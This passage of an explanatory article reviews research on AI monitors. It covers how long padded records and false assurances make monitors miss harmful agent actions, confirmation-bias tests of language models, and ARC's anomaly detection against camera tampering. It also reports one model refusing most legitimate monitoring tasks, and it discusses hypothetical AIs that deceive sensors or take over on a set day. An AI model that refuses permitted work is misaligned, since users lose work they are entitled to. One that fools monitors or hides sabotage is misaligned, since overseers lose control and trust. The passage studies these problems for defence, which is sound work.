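Most of these look like failures to notice. The added activity was unrelated and offered no excuse for the action, and the models could identify obvious dangerous actions when the record ended right after them. Reminding the monitor after every step to look for misconduct also helped with obvious actions, but not with subtler ones. These tests can't rule out that a long stretch of good behavior also makes a monitor more trusting.

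Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, found what looks like the opposite problem. They added harmless searches to lengthen the records of an AI agent that reads a user's emails and pays her debts. Each bad record had a nearly identical harmless version. Seven Claude models rated how suspicious the records were on a scale from 1 to 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the average scores of bad and harmless records shrank to about zero beyond 50,000 tokens. The paper's summary goes further, reporting that harmless records scored higher than bad ones beyond 30,000 tokens.

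Signal detection theory can reconcile the two results, because the monitors in both may have become worse at telling harmful records from harmless ones. The researchers who used 800,000 tokens had adjusted their prompts to keep false alarms on harmless records below 2%. With such a strict threshold, a monitor that gets worse at telling them apart misses more harmful records. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues compared average scores without a threshold, so the same decline could appear as higher suspicion scores for harmless records.

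Their standard prompt may also have contributed. It instructed the monitor not to treat an agent as suspicious for accessing information available to it or for acting without explicit authorization. The monitor was to count only sharing sensitive information externally, or using it for another nefarious purpose, as suspicious. Designers include such lines to prevent false alarms, but these lines also give the monitor an innocent explanation before it reviews the agent's actions.

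Yang, Muhamed and colleagues got better results by having one model list the relevant facts in neutral terms and another judge only that list. Beyond 50,000 tokens, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most of the four types of violation they tested. The comparison favors the new method, though, because its first step had instructions written for each type of violation, while the standard monitor received only general ones.

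Neutral wording sometimes led the second model to score one type of warning, a suspicious pattern of payments, too low because the plain list no longer conveyed what was wrong. But the standard prompt could fail completely on this type. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge between 80% and 100% of the records, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help launder money.

### How many misses are excuses

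In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 1,200 misses from six weak monitors. The model classified about half as failures to notice the harm and nearly a quarter as cases where the monitor described the harm but then accepted an innocent explanation for it.

Liu and Gao's data also allow a rough estimate of how many misses false assurances account for, based on verdicts instead of written reasons. Across three sets of functions, deepseek-chat missed about 137 of 290 flaws when it had false assurances. It caught 40 of those when it had true notes instead. But it caught 16 other flaws with the false assurances and missed them with the true notes, so some of the 40 were probably ordinary inconsistency. The false assurances therefore account for roughly 18% to 29% of the misses. The model missed most of the rest with true notes as well.

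Neither share would apply to every monitor. Liu and Gao gave the reviewer a false assurance every time, and real scanners are wrong less often. On the other hand, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning gets the agent's own explanation for every action. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to deceive it.

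Counting excuses in a monitor's written reasons will also miss some. A reviewer that skipped the flawed line because it trusted a false assurance leaves the same written reasons as one that read the line carelessly. Rerunning the case without the assurance can distinguish the two. If the reviewer then consistently flags the flaw, the assurance caused the miss. If it still finds nothing, removing false assurances won't help, and the reviewer needs a shorter record to review, a prompt to look at that line, or more skill.

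## Tests of whether language models look for evidence against their beliefs

The AI code reviewer in Liu and Gao's experiments could usually tell that a security check was missing when asked about it, but it often didn't look if a note said the check was there. Two recent experiments tested language models for confirmation bias more directly. One adapts a number puzzle from 1960 and counts how often a model tries something that contradicts its current guess. The other measures whether a model's opinions shift in a predictable direction as it reasons.

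### Wason's number puzzle

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers and gave a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. They announced their guess once they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

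Wason's rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but most students thought of something narrower. One tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four sets followed the rule, so she announced that it was adding two each time. Every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so no such set could have shown her that she was wrong. The set 2, 4, 7 would have shown her mistake immediately, because it follows Wason's rule but not hers.

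Six students got the rule right on their first announcement, 22 got it wrong and one never announced a rule. Wason compared each student's stated reasons with the sets the student tried next. The ratio of sets that conflicted with a reason to sets that fitted it averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. The six also tried more sets before announcing anything, an average of eight compared with fewer than four, so patience may explain part of their success.

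Hearing that they were wrong helped many of the others, and ten got the rule on their second announcement. But three students announced the same rule again in different words. One replaced "the middle number is the mean of the other two" with an equivalent rule about adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second to get the third. Wason compared this to magical thinking, where people blame a failed spell on the way someone pronounced it.

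### When it makes sense to test what fits

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) objected that the students' strategy is often a good one. They call it positive testing, which means trying cases that should have the property if the hypothesis is right, whereas negative testing means trying cases that should not have it.

Positive tests fail in Wason's puzzle because any set of numbers that fits the typical guess also fits the true rule. If the guess were still "goes up by two" but the true rule were "consecutive even numbers", the positive test 1, 3, 5 would refute the guess. Negative tests could not refute it, because any set that doesn't go up by two also breaks the true rule.

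People rarely know which of these situations they are in. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are the better bet when the property is rare and the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases. Let p be the share of cases that have the property, and suppose the hypothesis picks out the same share. The cases it wrongly includes are then exactly as numerous as the cases it wrongly leaves out, but the second kind are scattered through a much larger group. So

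(chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis) / (chance that a negative test does) = (1 − p) / p

Suppose a company's AI agents misbehave in 100 of 10,000 sessions, and a monitor's rule flags 100 sessions, 50 of them correctly. Checking a flagged session has a 50% chance of revealing a mistake by the monitor, while checking one of the other 9,900 has a chance of about 0.5%.

Checking flagged sessions reveals false alarms, though, while checking the rest reveals misses. Klayman and Ha therefore advise choosing the check that finds the more serious error. An employer may care most about avoiding incompetent hires, and so should check the people it accepts, but a doctor screening for a dangerous infection should re-examine people who tested negative. A company that reviews only flagged sessions will learn nothing about its monitor's miss rate, however efficient the reviews are.

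A positive test looks for something that should be there if a belief is true, so it can also show that the belief is false. For example, if the innocent explanation for the odd command is true, the start-up script should be in the list of scheduled jobs. If a model looks there and the script is missing, the explanation is less likely to be true. A model that runs only positive tests is therefore not necessarily biased, and it matters more whether its belief could fail them.

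### Two techniques that help people

In 1980 the psychologist Ryan Tweney and colleagues changed the answers in Wason's puzzle. Instead of "yes" and "no", people heard "DAX" for sets in increasing order and "MED" for all others, and had to discover both rules. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) reviews earlier studies and reports that about 60% of people get the increasing rule on their first announcement in this version, compared with about 20% in the original.

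Klayman and Ha point out that people in the DAX version ran even fewer negative tests than usual. They ran positive tests of two hypotheses instead of one, and a set that fits someone's idea of MED can easily turn out to be DAX. About 75% of people solved the puzzle when their example of MED was 6, 4, 2, but only about 20% did when it was 4, 4, 4. The set 6, 4, 2 differs from 2, 4, 6 only in direction, so it draws attention to the property the rule depends on.

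The other technique is to think in opposites. Branchini, Burro and Bianchi tested it with 120 people. They trained half of them to pick one property of the starting set at a time and try a set with the opposite property. If the new set still follows the rule, the property is irrelevant. More of the trained people found the rule, and they found it sooner.

Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, added a group that listed properties without reversing them, to test whether listing alone helped. Thinking in opposites nearly doubled the success rate. People who used it did not try more sets, but they repeated the same hypothesis less often and were more aware that the direction of the numbers might matter. Both techniques seem to help people think of better hypotheses as well as test the ones they have.

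### The puzzle for language models

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of the puzzle. They wrote 16 rules in groups of four and chose starting sets that fit all four rules in a group. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". Any of the four could be the hidden rule, which the model had to find without knowing the candidates.

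A game ran for 45 rounds. In each round the model stated its current guess, proposed three numbers as a test and learned whether they followed the hidden rule, but it got no feedback on the guess itself. Jhaveri and colleagues used one language model to judge whether any guess matched the hidden rule, and another to turn each guess into a short program that checked whether the next test fitted it. They then calculated the ratio of tests that didn't fit the guess to tests that did, counting only the rounds before the first correct guess. Wason compared each reason with all the sets that followed it, so his ratios are not directly comparable with theirs.

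The results cover eight models but are listed as eleven, because three Qwen3 models are counted twice, once with extended reasoning before each answer and once without. Each of the eleven played 80 games with a plain prompt and 80 with each of two prompts adapted from the human techniques.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Ratio, plain prompt | Success, plain prompt | Success, opposites | Success, DAX and MED |
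|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.35 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 0.72 | 23% | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.50 | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.37 | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.25 | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.15 | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.19 | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.14 | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Yes | 0.32 | 35% | 46% | 50% |
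| QwQ-32B | Yes | 0.36 | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.66 | 73% | 78% | 78% |

With the plain prompt, every ratio is below 1, so every model mostly ran tests that fitted its guess. A ratio of 0.14 means about one test in eight contradicted the guess. GPT-4o named the rule in nine games, each time in its first guess, before running any tests. In the other 71 games, it never found the rule in 45 rounds of testing.

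Extended reasoning raised the success rates of all three Qwen3 models, but their ratios fell by more than half. They evidently got better at the puzzle in some other way, perhaps by thinking of more rules or learning more from each answer. Newer models have replaced most of those in the table and probably succeed more often, but the Qwen3 results are a reason not to assume that their testing habits have also improved.

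### Whether contradicting tests cause success

Jhaveri and colleagues found that models with higher ratios solved more games, both with and without extended reasoning. This correlation is only limited evidence that a higher ratio helps models solve games, because the data include the same models under different prompts, and a prompt can change success and the ratio for separate reasons. The pattern also did not hold within every model. With extended reasoning and the plain prompt, the two smallest Qwen3 models had lower ratios in the games they solved than in the games they lost.

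Klayman and Ha's objection also applies here. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge it, but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, as Wason's was. However, three of the 16 are narrow. Fewer than one set in 500 consists entirely of prime numbers, and sets of numbers that all end in 1, or are all cubes, are rarer still. Suppose the hidden rule is "all end in 1" and a model guesses "negative numbers in descending order". If it tries −5, −20, −30, the answer is no, which refutes the guess. That test is still counted in the ratio as one that fitted the guess, and so as a sign of confirmation bias.

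A follow-up experiment came closer to isolating the effect of testing. Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules, said all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. The opposites prompt roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05. The success rate stayed at 79% for one and rose from 77% to 79% for the other. The smallest model's success rate rose more, from 69% to 78%.

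Jhaveri and colleagues attribute the small gains to the easier task, which left less room for a good strategy to help. Alternatively, thinking in opposites may mainly help models come up with the right rule, which is unnecessary when they have a list of candidates. The 2025 study of people fits this explanation, because thinking in opposites made them more aware of the property that mattered.

### What the two prompts achieved

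The opposites prompt instructed models to consider one feature of the example, imagine three numbers with the opposite feature, and test whether those numbers still followed the rule. The DAX prompt required two rules in every guess, one for each label. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but that average covers only the six models with extended reasoning. Across all eleven models, success rose from about 32% to 39%.

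When models answered without extended reasoning, the DAX prompt lowered average success from 19% to 13%, while the opposites prompt raised it to 25%. With the DAX prompt, Qwen3-32B dropped from 33% to 10%, and all of its successes came from its first guess. Perhaps keeping track of two rules was too much for models that answered in a line or two.

The DAX prompt's effect also varied with the kind of rule. On rules about positive and negative numbers, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success from 6 games out of 15 to 14. On rules about odd and even numbers, it lowered success from 13 to 8. Samples this small are unreliable, but a team that adopted the prompt after testing it on one kind of problem could make its system worse at another.

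The prompts also made models write more per turn, about 17% more with the opposites prompt and about 38% more with the DAX prompt, among the five reasoning models for which Jhaveri and colleagues give lengths. The extra text is the only drawback in a number puzzle, but in a real investigation each extra test might mean querying a server or interrupting someone's work.

### Training models to test differently

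A prompt written for one puzzle won't suit every task, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to build the habit into the models. They had a model play 1,600 practice games with the opposites prompt and collected its 72,000 tests, along with the reasoning before each one. They then trained the same model to produce those tests in response to the plain prompt. The training data included games the model had lost but left out its guesses, so the model learned how to test rather than which rules to name.

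The next table shows success before and after training, all with extended reasoning. The last column shows the untrained model's success with the opposites prompt.

| Task | Model | Before training | After training | Untrained, with opposites prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle, new rules | Qwen3-8B | 21% | 35% | 36% |
| Number puzzle, new rules | Qwen3-32B | 41% | 64% | 61% |
| Blicket test | Qwen3-8B | 32% | 34% | 40% |
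| Blicket test | Qwen3-32B | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 33% | 60% | Not tested |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 73% | 80% | Not tested |
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-8B | 30% | 40% | Not tested |
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-32B | 52% | 54% | Not tested |

On the number puzzle, training worked about as well as the prompt, although the smaller model's gain fell just short of statistical significance. Training the smaller model on the larger one's games helped more. It solved 44% of the puzzles when those games used the plain prompt and 59% when they used the opposites prompt, so it learned from both the larger model's better play and the opposites technique.

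The Blicket test comes from research on how children learn about causes. The player puts objects on a machine to work out which ones are "blickets" and what rule turns the machine on. The rule might require all the blickets, any of them, or exactly one. Training on the number puzzle raised the larger model's success rate by 20 percentage points. Its ratio of tests that contradicted its hypothesis to tests that fit it also rose, from 0.54 to 0.88. The smaller model's success rate rose by two points, which could easily be chance.

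The pattern was reversed in mathematics, where Jhaveri and colleagues gave the models hard competition problems from two collections, AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME. When a model answered wrongly, they told it so and let it try again, up to five times. The smaller model's gains were significant on both collections. The larger model's gains were not significant on either, perhaps because it already solved more problems and had less room to improve. The habit therefore transferred to one new kind of task in each model, but the task was different for each.

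The mathematics result also has less to do with confirmation bias than the others, because the model did not choose any tests. Someone who knew the answer told it that it was wrong, and it only had to try something different. Wason observed that "in real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences", and a monitor that wrongly clears a session is not usually told of the mistake.

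The training barely reduced the models' ability to do ordinary arithmetic. On a set of school-level word problems, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 92% to 90% and the larger model's stayed at 93%.

### Why a change of belief should average zero

The number puzzle only works when there is a right answer and a test to run. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that needs neither. The measure relies on the fact that a rational reasoner expects the average change in its own belief to be zero. If it expected to become more confident on average, it would already have grounds to be more confident now.

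The odd-command example from the first section has this property. The monitor starts with a 0.01 probability of misconduct. With probability 0.00599 it sees the command, and its belief jumps to about 0.835. Otherwise it sees nothing odd, and its belief drops to about 0.00503. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, equals the starting belief:

0.00599 × 0.835 + 0.99401 × 0.00503 ≈ 0.01

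The monitor can predict that its belief will probably fall slightly, but the rare large rise makes up for all the small falls, so the average change it should expect is zero. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

He and colleagues test for it by collecting a model's starting belief and its change of belief on many questions, then fitting a straight line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

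The slope M is the Martingale Score. M is zero if the starting belief doesn't help predict the change. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than low ones. He and colleagues call this pattern belief entrenchment.

Suppose a model starts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three questions, and its beliefs change by −0.06, 0 and +0.06. The starting beliefs differ from their average by −0.3, 0 and +0.3, and the average change is zero. The slope is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squares:

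M = (−0.3 × −0.06 + 0 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.06) / (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²) = 0.036 / 0.18 = 0.2

### Entrenchment in six models

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick on three kinds of question. In the first, the models estimated the probability of events listed on the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. In the second, they considered contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post views and invite counterarguments. In the third, they read the abstract and reviews of a scientific paper and decided whether a conference should accept it.

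The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Some received no special instructions, some were told to consider that they might be wrong, and some were told to argue only for what they already believed.

Fifty-one of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. Each figure in the table is the average of the 18 scores for one combination, calculated from He and colleagues' results.

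| Questions | Step-by-step reasoning | Debate with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.057 | 0.143 |

For paper acceptance, He and colleagues report a higher average for step-by-step reasoning, 0.086, which matches the average of these scores' absolute values. All three negative scores came from models told to argue only for their existing belief. Those instructions should have produced the strongest entrenchment, so either the models responded unexpectedly or the score doesn't always measure what its designers intended.

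Each score covers one step of reasoning, and the effect can build up. If every step increases a belief's distance from 0.5 by a tenth, a belief of 0.6 becomes about 0.76 after ten steps.

In He and colleagues' analysis, debate reduced entrenchment overall, and DeepSeek R1 showed less entrenchment than the other models. Advice to think critically barely helped, with an average score of 0.072 with the advice and 0.075 without any, a difference well within the margin of error. Warnings to the physics monitors and AI judges were similarly unreliable. The opposites prompt may have done better on the number puzzle because it gave the model a procedure to follow, rather than leaving it to work out how to be open-minded.

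### Entrenchment and accuracy

To find out whether entrenchment does harm, He and colleagues compared the scores with the models' accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A lower Brier score is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25.

In forecasting, combinations of model, instructions and reasoning method had worse Brier scores when their Martingale Scores were further from zero. Always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25. For step-by-step forecasts, the fitted line is slightly better than that at a Martingale Score of zero and worse at 0.04. Even the least entrenched forecasters barely beat a constant answer, so the comparison would be worth repeating with models that forecast well. He and colleagues did not demonstrate the link for paper acceptance, and they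 attribute this to the randomness of conference decisions. The link could not be tested on the opinions from r/ChangeMyView because they have no correct answers.

The link to accuracy matters because a model can get a positive score without reasoning badly if its starting beliefs are too close to 0.5. Suppose that events a model first rates at 0.7 happen 80% of the time, and events it rates at 0.3 happen 20% of the time. Good reasoning should then raise the high beliefs and lower the low ones, which gives a positive score while improving accuracy. The results on forecasting questions count against this explanation for those questions. Accuracy can't be checked this way on r/ChangeMyView, where the scores for step-by-step reasoning were highest.

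### Reading a belief from the outside

He and colleagues had GPT-4o read the question and the written reasoning and estimate a probability before the first step and after each one. They did this instead of asking the models how confident they were, because models often report their confidence poorly. They told GPT-4o to give its own belief as an independent observer, so the score measures how far the text would shift the belief of a reader like GPT-4o, which may differ from what the reasoning model would conclude. The two human judges' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 and 0.88, and the other judges' correlations fell within that range.

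That level of agreement leaves room for random error, which pushes the score down. If the judge reads a starting belief as too high by chance, the later change looks too low by the same amount. When the errors are independent of everything else,

measured score = (true score × V − E) / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true starting beliefs and E the variance of the errors. In the example with three questions, V is 0.06. A typical error of 0.077 makes E about 0.006, which cuts the measured score from 0.2 to 0.09. The same error would give a perfectly rational reasoner a score of −0.09. Some of the negative scores in the debates could come from this.

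GPT-4o received all the steps at once, with an instruction to base each probability only on the steps up to that point, and this could also have raised the score. If the later steps influenced its estimate of the starting belief, that estimate would lean in the direction the reasoning was about to go, and the change in belief would look predictable. Showing GPT-4o one step at a time could have prevented this.

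The score also can't show whether a model was biased on a particular question. A model that moves from 0.8 to 0.86 may have thought of a good argument. Only a pattern across many questions suggests bias, so an engineer could use the score to compare two models or two prompts, but not to decide which individual verdicts to distrust.

### Choosing a test and judging the result

Most of the AI monitors in the previous two sections had to judge a finished solution, function or record, and had no tests to choose. The number puzzle is more relevant to a monitor that can investigate, such as by opening files or querying a log. Even then, it measures only which tests a model chooses, and Jhaveri and colleagues distinguish their work from studies of how models evaluate evidence.

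In the puzzle, the answer is always a truthful yes or no, so a model can't dismiss a "no" as a faulty reading or find an innocent explanation for it. In a real investigation, people can do both. The crew at Macondo ran a test that could have refuted their first diagnosis, got a bad result three times, and explained it away to keep the diagnosis. They might have explained away the results of more tests of the same kind too.

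The experiment by He and colleagues is closer to a monitor's work because it tracks how a belief changes during reasoning. But the models received no outside evidence while they reasoned, and He and colleagues leave tests with such evidence to future research. A model could become overconfident when reasoning alone and still respond properly to an alarming log entry, or the reverse.

Some researchers also use "confirmation bias" for a model's tendency to accept whatever answer a question implies. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, found that wording substantially affected models' factual accuracy. If someone asks which health risks the flavoring MSG has been scientifically proved to cause, a model is likely to list some, although the scientific consensus is that MSG is safe. This is more like the effect of a false certificate on the physics monitors than like a poor choice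 of tests.

If monitors share the habit that He and colleagues describe, its effect would depend on the alarm threshold. Suppose reasoning moves a monitor's estimate away from 0.3 by a fifth of its distance from that point, and the threshold is 0.1, as in the odd-command example. A session that starts at 0.12 would end at 0.084 and not set off the alarm. A session that starts at 0.45 would end at 0.48 and set off the alarm either way. At this threshold, entrenchment would raise the miss rate and lower the false alarm rate. At a threshold of 0.5 it would do the opposite, because a session that starts at 0.48 would end at about 0.52 and set off the alarm.

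## Detecting a change in the reasons behind a prediction

A monitor that reasons without bias can still miss a deception that its world model predicts, because nothing it observes will contradict the prediction. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems safe, illustrates this with an AI system that has to protect a diamond in a vault from robbers. The system predicts what the vault's cameras will show after each possible plan, and picks a plan after which they will show the diamond. Locking the door is one such plan. Another is to let a robber take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens.

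If the system predicts well, it will assign a high probability, say 99%, to a picture of a diamond in both cases. When the picture appears, its surprise is 0.014 bits whether the diamond is safe or gone. A guard watching the screen can't tell which case it is either, because the picture is equally likely in both, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. But to predict the picture correctly in the second case, the system had to take the photograph into account, so something in its calculations must differ between the two.

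Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the diamond stands for people who are alive and well, and the cameras stand for all the sensors that might show otherwise. Adding cameras would not fully solve the problem, because a capable enough AI could deceive every sensor at once.

### Checking how the model reached its prediction

In 2022 Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, proposed a method called mechanistic anomaly detection:

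1. Collect trusted cases in which the cameras showed the diamond and it was really there.
2. Explain, from the model's internal workings, why it predicts a picture of the diamond in those cases.
3. When the model predicts the same picture in a new case, check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction.
4. If it doesn't, block the plan and investigate the case by slower, more reliable means.

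Engineers can add the investigated case to the training data, but repeated retraining may favor versions of the model that no longer set off the detector.

The explanation in the second step has to describe a mechanism. "The model learned to match reality" is true, but it also applies to the photograph. A mechanistic explanation might be that the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but this explanation no longer applies.

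An ordinary outlier detector can't detect a change in the reasons behind a prediction. Xu compares such detectors to a factory that measures its products and rejects any that are several standard deviations from the average. A picture of a diamond is an average picture, so the detector would pass it. The detector could also raise a false alarm over an unusual input that the model handles in the usual way. For example, it could flag two numbers larger than any in the model's training, even though the model adds them by the same method as before. Detectors based on reconstruction error or likelihood have the same limitation because they score the record, not the reasoning behind the prediction.

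A number can pass a test for primes for two different reasons. If n is prime, then xⁿ − x is divisible by n for every whole number x, so people test for primes by checking this. The number 561 also passes for every x, even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17, but the intermediate steps can differ from those for a prime. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing 67² = 4,489 by 561 leaves a remainder of 1. With a prime n, only remainders of 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave a remainder of 1, so the 67 shows that 561 passed for a different reason. ARC hopes that whenever a model can reach the same output by two clearly different mechanisms, there is an efficient way to tell them apart, but nobody has proved this in general.

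### An explanation broad enough to cover tampering

How often the alarm sounds depends on how broad the explanation is. "The model predicts what light will reach the lens" accounts for every trusted prediction, but it also accounts for the photograph, so the alarm would never sound. An explanation that includes the exact make of the lock would fail in almost every new case, and the alarm would sound constantly.

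Even a careful explanation of the model's predictions on the trusted cases may include tampering. None of those cases contain tampering, but the model may have given it a small probability in some of them, which a full explanation would include. ARC's solution is to consider every trimmed version of the explanation that still accounts for nearly all of the model's behavior on the trusted cases, say 99.9%. The detector raises the alarm if any of those versions fails to cover the new case.

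The table shows an invented example.

| Reason for predicting a diamond on camera | Share of trusted predictions it accounts for |
|---|---|
| The diamond stays behind a locked door | 98.95% |
| Twenty rare, harmless reasons | 0.05% each, 1% in total |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.05% |

An explanation that leaves out tampering still accounts for 99.95% of the predictions. The detector can therefore drop tampering from the explanation and flag any prediction that depends on it. But it can also drop any one of the harmless reasons, so it raises false alarms in about 1% of ordinary cases. Requiring the explanation to account for 99.99% of the predictions prevents those false alarms, but then the detector can't drop tampering either and fails to flag it. No threshold separates tampering from the harmless reasons, because the model gives tampering exactly the same probability as each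 of them.

The parts of the explanation also have to correspond to real parts of the model's workings. Otherwise, the detector could always trim the explanation to "the usual reason, except in this case" and flag everything.

### Counterexamples and replies

Filan imagined an AI that makes the same plan every day, to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Its reasoning on day 50 is arguably the same as on earlier days. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behavior in training must include the fact that day 50 had not yet arrived. That explanation no longer applies on day 50, so the detector raises the alarm even if nobody knows what the AI is about to do.

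The same rule would flag harmless changes, such as the first day of a new year. Xu accepts these false alarms when new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones, arguing that anything absent from a million trusted cases should turn up only about once in a million new cases. That is too optimistic if there are many kinds of rare event. A standard estimate of the chance that the next case involves something new is the number of things seen exactly once divided by the number of cases. If 10,000 of the million trusted cases each involved a reason that appeared only once, about 1% of new cases would involve a reason the detector had never seen. More trusted cases would reduce the false alarms.

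New situations that call for a new response are harder to deal with. In Filan's example, the devil appears and the AI can save the diamond only by beating him at chess. Xu conceded that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism from building walls to keep out robbers. He answered that the diamond may be in the vault for any reason, as long as it appears on camera for the normal reason. The detector should therefore check only the link between the diamond and the picture, not how the AI kept the diamond safe.

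To isolate that link, Xu adds a second sensor, a scale under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor detects it about half the time. Both detect it together in about 50% of cases, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because the same diamond sets off both. Suppose each sensor also independently gives a false reading in 1% of the cases without a diamond. Both will be wrong together in 0.01% of those cases, which is about 0.01% of all the cases where both detect a diamond. The detector can leave out that coincidence and still explain 99.9% of the joint readings, but it needs the diamond to explain them. It would therefore flag an AI that tampered with the two sensors separately, but not one that won the chess game.

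A fake of the right weight would probably defeat this version, because a single object would again set off both sensors. More sensors would make a convincing fake harder to produce.

Half-finished tampering tends to leave sensors in disagreement, which suggests a related test. If engineers could remove half of an AI's actions from its plan and predict the result, an honest plan might fail to protect the diamond, but all the cameras would show that it was gone. A tampering plan might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. The test can raise a false alarm when a robber is trying to hack the cameras and an honest AI is defending them, because removing half of the AI's defenses would also leave the cameras in disagreement. It can miss tampering when a dishonest AI hires someone else to do all of it, because removing the hiring from the plan removes all the tampering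 too.

The hardest counterexample is an AI that always does whatever best serves its long-term aims. In training that means being helpful, and later it may mean betraying its users, so the same explanation covers both behaviors. ARC hopes the decision to be honest will have stayed constant in training, like the date check, so that a change in it would count as an anomaly. But this works only if the training cases were clean. If the AI had already got away with small acts of sabotage during training, sabotage would be part of its normal behavior.

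### Using a slow trusted model to define normal

ARC also studies an easier version of the problem. Suppose a company trusts a slow model, which reasons at length before answering, and has trained a fast one to give the same answers. An anomaly is then any case where the two models would give different answers. Researchers no longer have to define which new situations are harmless. They only need a way to detect a disagreement without running the slow model every time.

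In principle the fast model contains the necessary information, because it learned to match the slow one. That information is hard to extract because the two models may work in completely different ways. A chess program that searches every possible continuation and a neural network that picks a move without searching will often choose the same move, but no part of the network has to correspond to any part of the search. If the slow model also looks things up online, an explanation of why its outputs match the fast model's has to include facts about what is on the internet.

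The company could run the slow model on a random 1% of cases. That would give a good estimate of how often the fast model goes wrong, but only a 1% chance of catching a single catastrophic act.

### Alice and Bob

Most researchers who test these ideas look for statistical differences in a model's internal activity rather than seek a full explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice. When it contained a name from another group, such as Bob, the models were trained to use a faulty rule of thumb that still sometimes gave the right answer.

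The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. Johnston and colleagues tested them on hard questions with 24 new names, half Alice-like and half Bob-like. The original version of the task used only "Alice" and "Bob", so detectors could do well just by recognizing the name. With more names, the detectors' scores on Mistral fell for most tasks.

One group of detectors measured how far the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) were from those in the trusted cases. Another used attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if part of the network's activity were replaced with its average. Attribution comes closer to measuring the reason for an answer because it depends on which parts of the network influenced that answer.

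The next table gives AUCs, where guessing would score 0.5. The "best" columns show the highest AUC among all detectors and network layers.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Logical inference | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
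| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

An operator could not pick the best detector in advance, so the averages better indicate practical performance. Some of the low scores also have causes other than weak detectors. Llama never properly learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on the inference and science questions, so there was little to detect. On the science and population questions, the right answer happened to be nearly always "true" in the easy cases and "false" in the hard ones, which made normal hard cases look unusual. Neither problem affected the sentiment task. Both models had learned the two behaviors, but the average detector still did no better than chance on Mistral and barely better on Llama.

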